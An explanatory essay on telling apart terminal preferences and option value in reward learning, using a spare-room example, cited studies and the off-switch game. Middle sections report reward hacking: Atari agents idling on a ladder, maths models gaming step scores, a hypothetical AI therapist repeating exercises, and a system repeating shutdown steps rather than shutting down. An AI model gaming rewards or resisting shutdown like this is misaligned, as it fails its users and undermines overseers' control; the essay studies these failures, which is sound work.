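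Comparing clips with different starting points would help tell the accounts apart. Suppose Ana compares a clip of this year, in which she keeps the room empty, with a clip of next year, in which her mother needs the room and moves in. If Ana is waiting for news, the clips are worth 9 and 14, so she picks the second about 99 percent of the time. Under the third account, they are worth 9 and 9.5, so she picks the second only about 62 percent of the time.

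But this works only if she judges by bootstrapped return. If she judges by regret, she finds both clips equally good under either account, because each shows the best action available. The people in the delivery study were somewhere in between. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state so that the model can also fit people who judge by regret. But if that term can take any value, it can absorb h(start), and the learner again cannot choose between the accounts.

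Even a learner that gets both functions right doesn't know how much of the value is option value. It learns that having the room free next year is worth 9 to Ana. It would learn the same number if she had already promised the room to a cousin who will pay 9 for it, even though she would then have nothing left to decide. In the original example, 2 of the 9 comes from hearing about her mother before choosing what to do. To find the 2, the learner would have to know what news Ana expects and when, which it can't work out from the single number it has learned for a free room.

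## How much harm does confusing the two do?

An assistant that misreads why Ana keeps the room empty may act against what she wants. If she is only keeping her options open, it may leave the room empty even when she has a good use for it. If she values the empty room itself, it may fill the room as soon as a good use comes up.

### One step short of the goal

Marklund and colleagues show how bad the first error can be with an example that has only three states:

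- In the common state, the agent (the program that acts) earns 0 per step. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In the intermediate state, it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which always works.
- At the goal it earns M, a large reward, and then returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step over the long run. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 percent. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no plan does better.

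Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, always moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore goes to the intermediate state and never leaves. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

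The learned reward is still much higher at the goal than in the intermediate state, but the agent can do better by staying in the intermediate state. It can spend at most one step in 102 at the goal, so the goal can add only about 0.2 to its average reward per step. It can spend almost every step in the intermediate state, so it will stay there if the learned reward for that state is above about 0.2 per step.

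### How much confusion does it take?

Marklund and colleagues measure the error by its degree of conflation, β. A learned reward r̂ has degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

This is the true reward at 0 and the value function V at 1. V is the total reward an agent can expect from a state beyond what it would collect at the best average rate. If we set V at 0 for the common state, it is about 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. The common and intermediate states differ so much in value because the intermediate state is one certain step from the goal, while the common state is usually a long way off.

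With M at 20 and ε at 1 percent, the learned rewards and their consequences are:

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward of the intermediate state | Apparent average from going for the goal | Apparent average from staying in the intermediate state | True average of the plan that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
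| 1 | 18.6 | 0.38 | 18.6 | −1 |

A degree of 0.05 does no harm, and a degree of 0.1 does as much harm as possible. The switch comes at about 0.061. When ε is small, it comes at roughly

β = 1/M + ε

The first term is the degree of conflation needed to cancel the penalty for staying in the intermediate state, and the second is the degree needed to outweigh the goal. Both shrink as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit. This is why Marklund and colleagues could prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible outcome once M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a degree of 0.1, their proof requires M to be above 900, though the table shows that 20 can be enough.

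Complete confusion, where the learned reward equals the value function, leads to the worst outcome under even weaker conditions. The standard method learns this reward when people compare single steps by bootstrapped return. At an ε of 1 percent, the worst outcome then follows whenever M is above about 1.01. Reaching a goal worth less than 1 would lose more reward than it gained, so this condition holds for nearly every goal worth pursuing.

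### Which situations are like this?

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when the agent can't visit some high-reward states often, but can visit other states with high value and well-below-average reward as often as it likes.

The intermediate state in the example isn't an option, since the agent has nothing to learn by waiting there. But options often have both features, because a person can usually keep an option, and using it often uses it up. The landowner, for example, does best to build once the building would be worth twice its cost. The right to build is then worth as much as the building costs. Suppose a program credits each year of waiting with a tenth of the building's cost. At 4 percent interest, collecting that credit forever is worth two and a half times what the owner would gain by building, so the program will leave the plot empty.

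The paper's more realistic example is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check locks. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers the urge and resists acting on it, perhaps for a minute at first and later for longer. A system that learns its reward from professionals' choices between transcripts may credit the short exercises for the recovery they lead to. Suppose it assigns a reward of 1 to each short exercise and 20 to the cure, and proper treatment takes nine exercises and a final session that completes the cure. That treatment earns 29, and then the patient leaves. A therapist that repeats the one-minute exercise forever has earned more by the thirtieth session.

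They apply the same reasoning to switching a system off. If a person ultimately wants the system to shut down, steps towards shutdown are valuable, and a learned reward function may assign reward to those steps. The system could then earn more by repeating them than by shutting down, because it earns nothing after shutdown.

These cases are only illustrations. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also doubt that their definition will hold exactly in practice, because a reward learned from real people is unlikely to be a neat mixture of r and V. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the plan with the highest learned reward. A weaker agent that mostly copied people would pass through the intermediate state as they do.

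### Stuck on a ladder

Something similar happened in early experiments with learned rewards. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The agents' reward came from a model trained on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long, in some cases with extra comparisons that favoured an expert's play. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent did much worse in three of the games, and its learned reward rose as its real score collapsed.

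One of the three was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video of one run in which the learned reward is high while the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, another agent kept walking back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Both games have the two features, because the agent can reach the goal only once but can stay close to it indefinitely.

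However, the ladder example doesn't show that people's hopes for the future got into the reward, because in most of the experiments the comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the better score. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the reward models were exploitable because they got the timing of rewards slightly wrong. If a clip shows an agent climbing a ladder and then scoring, the comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the reward model can give some of the credit to the climb. The experiment is better evidence of the effects of misplaced credit than of its cause.

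The runs with human judges are more informative. The instructions asked judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but in *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball, which is a means to scoring, than about scoring itself. The reward learned from these judgments sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In other games, judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agents got trapped in repetitive behaviour that made no progress.

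Ibarz and colleagues found that the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen, and that a continuing supply of new comparisons corrected it. That is encouraging, but the correction may depend on people judging a clip by what happens in it. If they judge it by where it is heading, an agent near the top of a ladder will keep looking promising, however many comparisons they make.

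### Isn't it harmless to reward progress?

Engineers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may never reach it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time when rewarded only at the goal, and every time when given extra rewards that people had designed. So a learned reward with some value mixed in may just help an agent learn faster.

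Whether it does depends on the form of the extra reward. Potential shaping is harmless, as the three-state example shows. Give the intermediate state a potential of 2 and the other states a potential of 0, and compare this with a plain bonus of 2 for every step spent there:

| | True reward | With a potential of 2 | With a bonus of 2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the common to the intermediate state | 0 | 2 | 0 |
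| Staying in the intermediate state | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Moving from the intermediate state to the goal | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Returning from the goal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average from going for the goal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Average from staying in the intermediate state | −1 | −1 | 1 |

With the potential, the agent gains 2 when it enters the intermediate state and loses 2 when it leaves, so this still encourages it to go there but not to stay. With the bonus, it gains 2 for every step it stays. A reward function equal to the value function works like the bonus. To be harmless, the reward would have to be the change in value from one state to the next.

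In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had an AI model look at pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and pick the one closer to completing a task, then trained a second model to predict its answers. When they added the second model's output directly to the true reward, agents learned worse behaviour on three of the five main tasks. When they used it as a potential, agents learned faster than with the true reward alone on all five. In a separate test where every comparison was wrong, agents that used it as a potential still eventually learned the task.

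This supports the objection only when the true reward is already available. Müller and Kudenko had it because the simulation registered when the robot had finished the task. A learner that has only Ana's comparisons is still trying to find her true reward, so it has no true reward to add a potential to.

Without that protection, extra rewards can easily go wrong. In the grid world with the key and the door, a language model wrote one reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 bicycle-riding program that earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it, and a 2016 boat-racing program that kept hitting the same targets and never finished the lap. Giving a bonus only once prevents this kind of circling, though Wang and colleagues point out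 that it can still change which route looks best.

Training language models to reason has led to a similar failure. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on maths problems, using another model to score each step of a solution. When the scores were added up, the models learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training soon collapsed. For one model, the average result on five maths tests fell from 39.5 to about 30. Judging each solution by its worst step instead raised the average to 49.3. The scores measured whether a step was correct, not what it might lead to, so this doesn't test the effect of confusing terminal preferences with option value. But here too, the models could repeat a rewarded step more easily than they could solve the problem.

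### Treating an end as a mere option

Now suppose Ana's mother has moved in with Ana's brother for good. If Ana kept the room only for her mother, she should rent it out, and she loses 4 a year if an assistant leaves it empty. An assistant using the reward learned from her clips in the previous section would make this mistake, because that reward is 1 higher for a year with an empty room than for a year with a tenant.

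But Ana may get pleasure worth 5 a year from having the room empty. An assistant that thinks she was only waiting for news will now find a tenant. She gains 4 in rent and loses 5 in pleasure, so the mistake leaves her 1 a year worse off.

Treating the means as an end is four times as costly here, but only because the rent is high. If the rent is R, somewhere between 0 and 5, the two mistakes cost R and 5 − R:

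| Rent per year | Leaving the room empty when she only wanted the option | Letting the room when she enjoys it empty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

An assistant that places no value on the empty room itself would rent it out for almost nothing. The second error therefore does the most harm when Ana has the least to gain from renting out the room.

The assistant also knows less about how large that damage could be. If it leaves the room empty by mistake, Ana loses the rent, which it can look up. If it lets the room by mistake, the loss depends on how much she enjoyed the room, and her past choices may show only that she valued that enjoyment more than the rent. If the enjoyment was worth 12 a year to her, letting the room costs her 8.

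Some mistakes of this kind do little harm because the person can refuse. If Alice enjoys vegetables but her assistant thinks she eats them only for her health, it may offer her a healthy ice cream, which she can turn down. The error is much more serious when it destroys something that people value for its own sake.

Erin, from an earlier section, would pay $40 a year to keep a distant forest wild, $25 of it for the forest's existence and $15 for what botanists might find there. Suppose a planner treats the whole $40 as the value of waiting for the botanists. If the botanists finish their survey and find nothing, the planner will conclude that the forest no longer matters to Erin and let a company clear it.

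If 1,000 people feel as she does, and the cleared land would earn $15,000 a year, clearing it loses $10,000 a year forever, which at 5 percent interest equals losing $200,000 at once. If all 1,000 had cared only about the botanists' news, keeping the forest would have been the mistake, at a cost of $15,000 a year. But the planner could still have cleared the land at any time, and the total cost, discounted at the same rate, would have taken more than 22 years to reach $200,000.

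## Which observations would tell the motives apart?

Erin's planner could have avoided clearing the forest by watching what people did once the botanists had finished. Anyone who kept paying $25 a year after that had nothing left to wait for. The same idea works for Ana's spare room. Every possible motive leads her to leave it empty this year, so an observer has to find a change in her situation that would matter to her under one motive but not another.

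### Six changes to the spare room

As before, an ordinary tenant pays 4 a year for two years. Ana is either waiting for news, with a one-half chance of a need worth 14, or enjoying the empty room by 4.5 a year. The table gives her totals for keeping the room empty this year and for letting it:

| What changes | Waiting for news: keep | Waiting for news: let | Likes the room empty: keep | Likes the room empty: let |
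|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| She learns now that her mother won't come | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Her brother promises to house their mother if she needs it | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| The tenant will leave after a year | 9 | 13 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Ana will sell the house at the end of this year | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Her mother will certainly come, which is worth 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| There is a one-quarter chance of a need worth 28 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

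In the five rows between the first and the last, Ana rents out the room if she was waiting for news and keeps it if she likes it empty. But an observer can't choose what the news will be. If Ana learns that her mother will need the room, she keeps it under either motive, so the observer learns nothing about why she kept it before.

The row where the 7 is certain separates option value from other kinds of instrumental value. A one-half chance of 14 is also worth 7 on average, so this row removes only Ana's uncertainty. If she now lets the room, the chance to wait and see decided her earlier choice.

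In the bottom row, her choice stays the same under both motives, so the observer has to measure how strongly she prefers it, for example by raising the rent offered until she accepts a two-year tenant. If she is waiting for news, she originally accepts at about 4.67 a year, but at 5.60 once the need is half as likely and twice as valuable. If she likes the room empty, she accepts at 4.50 in both cases. The increase under the first motive is surprising, since an observer might expect her to care less about a need that has become less likely.

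### Two more explanations

Ana may also be putting off a hard decision between the rent and her mother's comfort, or she may like having the choice for its own sake. Suppose having the choice is worth 5 to her and her mother doesn't affect her decision. Keeping the room is then worth 5 + 4 = 9, and renting it out is worth 8.

Two further tests help with these. The first uses the home gym that she would never build. The second changes the default, so that a letting agency will put a tenant in the room unless she objects.

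| Test | Waiting for news | Likes the room empty | Likes having the choice | Finds it hard to decide | Fails to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother won't come | lets | keeps | keeps | lets | news from difficulty; room from choice |
| Her brother will house their mother | lets | keeps | keeps | lets | news from difficulty; room from choice |
| The tenant will leave after a year | lets | keeps | lets | lets | news, choice and difficulty |
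| Ana will sell the house | lets | keeps | lets | lets | news, choice and difficulty |
| Her mother will certainly come (worth 7) | lets | keeps | keeps | keeps | room, choice and difficulty |
| The need is rarer but greater | wants more rent | no change | no change | unclear | room from choice; difficulty from any |
| A small fee keeps the gym possible | refuses | refuses | pays | refuses | news, room and difficulty |
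| An agency lets the room unless she objects | objects | objects | objects | stays silent | news, room and choice |

The column on difficulty is the least certain, because people find decisions hard for different reasons. Its entries are based on the assumption that Ana finds it hard to compare having her mother there with getting the rent. She doesn't have to make that comparison if her mother isn't coming, and a short lease lets her take the money without settling the matter. If her mother is certain to come, Ana has all the facts but still has to compare the two.

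No two of these tests can tell all four explanations apart, but some sets of three can. For example, an observer could see whether Ana lets the room when her mother isn't coming, when the tenant will leave after a year, and when her mother is certain to come. If she lets it all three times, she was waiting for news, and if she never does, she likes it empty. If she lets it only to the tenant who will leave, she likes having the choice. If she refuses only when her mother is certain to come, she finds it hard to decide.

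Real people often have several motives at once, and then a yes or no can mislead. Suppose Ana is waiting for news but also gets a pleasure of 2 a year from the quiet. She will accept 4 from a tenant who leaves after a year, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the quiet at all. Asking for a price fixes this. The room is free next year whether or not she takes this tenant, so everything to do with next year cancels, and the lowest rent she accepts is exactly her pleasure of 2. (Comparing clips that end in the same state helps a learner for the same reason.)

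### Ana has to believe the change

What matters in every test is what Ana thinks has changed. Suppose she refuses the tenant who says he will leave after a year. She may like the room empty, or she may not trust him. If she thinks there is a chance p that he really will leave, letting the room to him is worth

4 + 9p + 4(1 − p) = 8 + 5p

If p is below one in five, that is less than the 9 from keeping it. An observer who knew the lease was watertight would mistake her distrust for a preference for empty rooms.

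News has the same problem. If a doctor says that Ana's mother won't need care, but Ana still puts the chance above 40 percent, she keeps the room. People in the same market can disagree about how easy it is to undo a trade, as buyers and sellers did at the sportscard show. So before inferring a motive from Ana's choice, the observer should find out what she expects, for instance by asking her or offering her a small bet on whether the tenant will leave.

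### Why two settings can be enough

Behaviour in the original setting can't rule out the third account of Ana, in which she gets 4.5 of enjoyment from the empty room this year and everything she could do with it next year is worth 4.5 less.

The tenant who leaves after a year does rule out the third account. If she is waiting for news, accepting him is worth 13 to her and keeping the room empty is worth 9. Under the third account, accepting him is worth only 8.5, which is 4 this year plus a room worth 4.5 next year, so she prefers to keep the room empty, which is still worth 9. Under the standard model of noisy choice, she would accept him about 98 percent of the time if she is waiting for news and 38 percent of the time under the third account. If we replace the 4.5 with any other number h, she prefers the tenant by 4 − h, so we can infer h from the strength of her preference.

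Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose an observer sees someone act on the same reward function in two settings, which differ in what actions lead to or in how much the future counts. Many reward functions could explain the behavior in each setting, but the true one must explain both. If the settings differ enough, the only reward functions that do so are the true one and those that differ from it by the same constant in every state. The constant doesn't matter, since adding 3 to the reward in every state wouldn't change the person's behavior.

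Changing the discount factor can also separate the motives. If Ana were waiting for news and gave next year half weight, she would let the room, because letting it would be worth 6 and keeping it 4.5. Under the third account, keeping it would be worth 6.75, so she would keep it. Nobody can directly change Ana's discount factor, but her employer could have a similar effect by telling her there is an even chance of a transfer abroad, after which she would have no use for the house.

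The theorem has demanding assumptions. The observer must know what each action leads to in both settings, how much the person discounts the future and how noisy their choices are, and must see enough behaviour in every state. In practice, the settings also have to differ enough for the two accounts to predict noticeably different choices. If the new tenant has only a 1 percent chance of leaving after a year, one account predicts that Ana accepts him 27.9 percent of the time and the other predicts 27.0 percent. The theorem still applies, but the observer would need to see thousands of choices like Ana's to detect the difference.

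Cao and colleagues also covered people who face a known end date. An observer can infer the reward directly from what a person does at the end, because nothing comes afterwards, and then work backwards. This is the test in which Ana sells the house. It works only if her tastes don't depend on the date and her actions can take her to enough different states before time runs out.

### What more settings can't reveal

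The condition in that theorem is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the equations from the two settings as one matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of equations that don't follow from the others. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The same check works for three or more settings.

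They also proved that if some part of the situation changes on its own, whatever the person does, no number of settings is enough to recover the whole reward. This applies to Ana because her mother's health changes in this way. Suppose her mother needing care would make Ana miserable and lower her reward by 20 units. The loss would be the same whether the room is empty, let or full of gym equipment, so it never affects what she does with the room.

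The tests above still work despite this, since an observer can still learn how much Ana likes the room empty. But this matters to an assistant that could find her mother a better doctor, because it couldn't tell from the room how much Ana would value that.

Rolland and colleagues therefore don't require recovering the whole reward. It is often enough that every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour leads to the right behaviour in the next setting. In one simulation, agents crossed a grid while wind pushed them, and the odds of each wind direction varied between settings. The observer never recovered the full reward, but after four settings, further ones added nothing, and the learned reward produced the best behaviour under new winds. In another simulation, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied randomly. Two settings weren't enough to identify the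 reward, but when the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

All these results hold only if the reward stays the same across settings. That condition may fail if the observer compares different people or follows one person for years. For example, someone who kept a room for her mother at 40 may have grown fond of the empty room by 50.

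### Choosing the test

So far the observer has waited for Ana's life to change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how quickly an experimenter could find a reward function by designing the settings. They first imagined an experimenter with unlimited power, who could offer a choice between two states, each lasting forever. Ana, for instance, would choose between a room that is always empty and one that always has a tenant. Neither room ever changes, so she has no news to wait for and no later choice to protect, and only the reward can explain her choice.

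Repeating this for pairs of states finds the best and the worst. The experimenter then asks the person to choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between those two. If the person finds a state exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, its reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test many states at once, and each answer halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of experiments grows very slowly with the number of states and the accuracy required. For 100 states and an accuracy of about one part in a hundred, roughly 20 experiments are enough.

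Nobody can offer Ana an eternally empty room, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from the settings available, such as mazes with movable walls. An agent that always walks to square x may value only x, or it may also value square y, which it passes on the way. If it goes to y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, it must value y for its own sake. Their work assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the person never makes a mistake.

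They recommend always picking the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does. They proved that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. Inferring the rewards from a single maze worked badly in their simulations. The best square was worth 10, and even the most successful of more than a thousand attempts misjudged some square by more than 5.

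Under the rule, a test of Ana's motives is better if every possible result would rule out at least one of them. Observing her response to a tenant who leaves after a year is therefore a better test than observing her response to news about her mother, because the observer would learn nothing from the second test if her mother turned out to need the room.

### How much does next year count?

Most of these tests require knowing Ana's discount factor, γ. An observer who doesn't know it can infer it from a change that affects her future but not her present. Suppose the rent that new tenants will pay next year rises from 4 to 6, while this year's offer stays the same. If she is waiting for news, she will collect the extra 2 half the time, so her preference for keeping the room strengthens by ½ × 2 × γ, which equals her discount factor.

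Economists have applied this idea to health insurance. Under one American prescription drug plan, patients paid 25 percent of the cost once their yearly spending passed $275, and the full cost once it passed $2,510. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only on reaching $2,510, while one who looked ahead and was nearing that amount late in the year would cut back sooner.

Such a change doesn't always reveal the discount factor, although several published studies have said it does. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that in general it narrows the possibilities to a short list, leaving aside values very close to 1. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the behaviour equally well. A person may respond weakly because they care little about the future,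 or because they care a lot about it but the change makes little difference in the long run.

This problem doesn't arise for Ana, because her story ends next year, or when one of the actions ends the decision for good, as letting the room to an ordinary tenant does. Abbring and Daljord do assume that people know the true odds, and that the researcher knows the pattern of randomness in their choices and the reward for one reference action. If people also give extra weight to the present over every later date, researchers have two unknown numbers to find instead of one and need at least two such changes, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

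### Predictions that don't depend on the motive

An observer can sometimes predict how Ana will respond to a higher rent without knowing which account is true. Suppose the rent rises from 4 to 5 in both years. Letting the room now brings 10. If Ana is waiting for news, keeping it brings ½ × 14 + ½ × 5 = 9.5. Under the third account, keeping it brings 4.5 this year and an average of 5 next year, which is also 9.5. Under both accounts, then, she will let the room.

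Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out when this happens for a broad class of changes, including changes in what people can choose. They studied firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use land, and found both kinds of prediction in each case.

In Ana's case, adding a known sum to a reward is safe because the sum is the same under every account, but multiplying a reward is unsafe. If the rent doubled, a learner using the third account might double its estimate for letting the room next year from −0.5 to −1, when the right figure under that account is 3.5. Changing where an action leads is also unsafe, which is why the tenant who leaves after a year makes a good test.

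### How well do people read each other?

People make inferences like these every day. Chris Baker and colleagues (2017) showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tended to conclude that the student had been hoping for a third truck, a Mexican one, that wasn't there that day. The detour only made sense as a search for information, and from it viewers inferred both a desire for a truck they never saw and a false hope about where it was.

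Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested a simpler skill in more detail. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing what somebody had chosen and what they had turned down. About half of the students saw choices between bags of sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate one particular shock.

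These rankings correlated closely with those of a model that reasons backwards from a choice to the preferences that would produce it, at 0.98 for sweets and between 0.90 and 0.93 for shocks. The strength of the evidence depended heavily on what the person had turned down. Taking one sweet over four different single sweets was the strongest evidence of liking it. Taking a bag with that sweet and three others over a bag with just one sweet was weak evidence, because nearly anyone would do that.

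The students were therefore considering who else would have made the same choice, not just whether a person who loved the sweet would have made it. A model based on only the second question got the order badly wrong, with a correlation of −0.51. Ana's neighbours would also do well to consider both questions. All four motives lead to an empty room, so the empty room is weak evidence for any one of them. If Ana turns down a trustworthy tenant who will leave in a year, that is strong evidence that she likes the room empty.

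This evidence is limited in two ways. The people who chose the sweets were imaginary, so the experiment shows that students reason in a sensible and similar way, but not that they judge real people correctly. The choices also didn't involve the future, as they would if someone were saving a sweet for later or waiting to hear which one was fresh. A neighbour would be most likely to misjudge Ana in cases like those.

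### Why not just ask her?

The obvious step is to ask Ana why the room is empty. If she says "in case my mother needs it", the observer learns what the news is about and roughly when to expect it, which would be very hard to infer from her behaviour. A learner that sees only her choices could test hundreds of explanations before it tried one involving her mother. Ana can also say how likely she thinks her mother is to come and whether she would trust a tenant to leave. Every test in this section depends on these two beliefs.

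The reason Ana gives may still be wrong. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. Almost none mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had played a part. Ana could be just as mistaken about her room. She could also be tactful, since caring for her mother sounds better than not wanting a stranger in the house.

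Even an honest and accurate answer can be too vague to tell the motives apart. She might say "I want to keep my options open" if she were waiting for news, if she liked having the choice, or if she couldn't face the decision. People also rarely say how much a reason matters to them. She may be both thinking of her mother and enjoying the quiet, but mention only the reason that comes to mind.

A better question describes a change and asks what she would do, such as "If your brother offered to take your mother in, would you rent out the room?" This is the same test as before, but the brother doesn't have to make the offer. The question is easy to ask and can cover situations that may never arise. People do misjudge what they would do, so her answer is weaker evidence than seeing her rent out the room, but it is much more specific than a stated reason.

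The observer can also check Ana's stated reason later. If she says she is keeping the room for her mother, she should rent it out soon after her mother settles somewhere else. If it is still empty a year later despite decent offers, either her mother was never the whole reason or Ana has come to like the room as it is.

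## What should an assistant do while it cannot tell?

Another year of watching might show why Ana keeps her room empty, but her assistant may have to act before then. Suppose her mother has moved in with Ana's brother for good. A tenant offers 4 a year for a two-year lease that Ana can't end early, and the assistant has to reply this week. If Ana was keeping the room only for her mother, accepting gains her 8. If she values having the room empty at 5 a year, accepting leaves her 2 worse off, because she gives up 10 to earn 8.

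The assistant doesn't know why Ana kept the room, couldn't undo the lease after committing her to it, and could learn more first. Holding off therefore has quasi-option value for the assistant, as it did for Ana while she waited to hear about her mother.

### When is a question worth asking?

Let p be the chance that Ana likes the room empty. The assistant has three sensible courses:

- It can accept now, which brings in 8.
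- It can turn the tenant down, leave the room empty for a year and watch what Ana does. If she likes it empty, she gets 10 over the two years. If not, the assistant finds a tenant for the second year and she gets 4. The average is 4 + 6p.
- It can ask her. A truthful answer leads to 10 if she likes the room empty and 8 if she doesn't. If the interruption costs her 0.5, the average is 7.5 + 2p.

| Chance that Ana likes the room empty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
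|---|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait a year and watch | 4.6 | 7 | 9.4 |
| Ask first | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Best choice | accept | ask | wait |

At even odds, waiting is worth 7. It would be worth 6.5 if the assistant learned nothing during the year, so the quasi-option value of waiting is 0.5. That isn't enough to make up for the lost rent, so accepting at once is better. Asking is better than either because the answer comes before any rent is lost.

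In general, the assistant should ask if the cost of asking is below both 2p and 4(1 − p). Here 2p is the average loss from accepting when Ana would rather keep the room empty, and 4(1 − p) is the average rent she loses while the assistant waits to find out. At a cost of 0.5, asking is best when p is between 0.25 and 0.875. At a cost above about 1.33, it is never best. If a friend wanted the room for a short stay, and every sum were a tenth as large except the 0.5 cost of asking, the stakes would be too low for the assistant to ask at any p.

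These figures assume that Ana answers correctly. If one answer in six is wrong, asking at even odds is worth exactly 8, the same as accepting without a word. (This allows for the assistant watching her for a year after she says that she likes the room empty.)

### A system that knows it doesn't know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both get the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

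Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. The robot learns to help the person reach her goals without adopting them itself, so if it sees that she wants coffee, it learns to fetch her coffee, not to want coffee. The person also has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But the robot would then probably make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

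*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then examines when such a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two numbers: the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and the expected loss avoided in the cases where it is bad. For Ana's lease, these are 8(1 − p) and 2p, so at even odds the gain is 1. The model subtracts nothing for asking, so the robot never loses by deferring to someone who makes no mistakes.

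The gain disappears if the robot is certain, since the robot then learns nothing from the person's decision. If the robot is certain and the person makes mistakes, the robot does better to overrule her. Overruling is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But if a robot is made more uncertain than its evidence warrants for the sake of safety, it will defer when it could have helped. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

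The assistant can also learn from a correction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, treats a correction as a comparison. If Ana stops the assistant from accepting the tenant, she has preferred no lease to the lease. Under the standard model of noisy choice, she would do this about 88 percent of the time if she likes the room empty and almost never if she doesn't. One correction would take the assistant from even odds to near certainty that she likes it empty. That conclusion is too strong, because she may have stopped it for some other reason, such as the tenant's manner. If other reasons would lead her to stop one lease in five, the same correction takes the assistant only to 82 percent.

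### Reading a signal

Ana's ordinary behaviour may leave the assistant's odds unchanged however long it watches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

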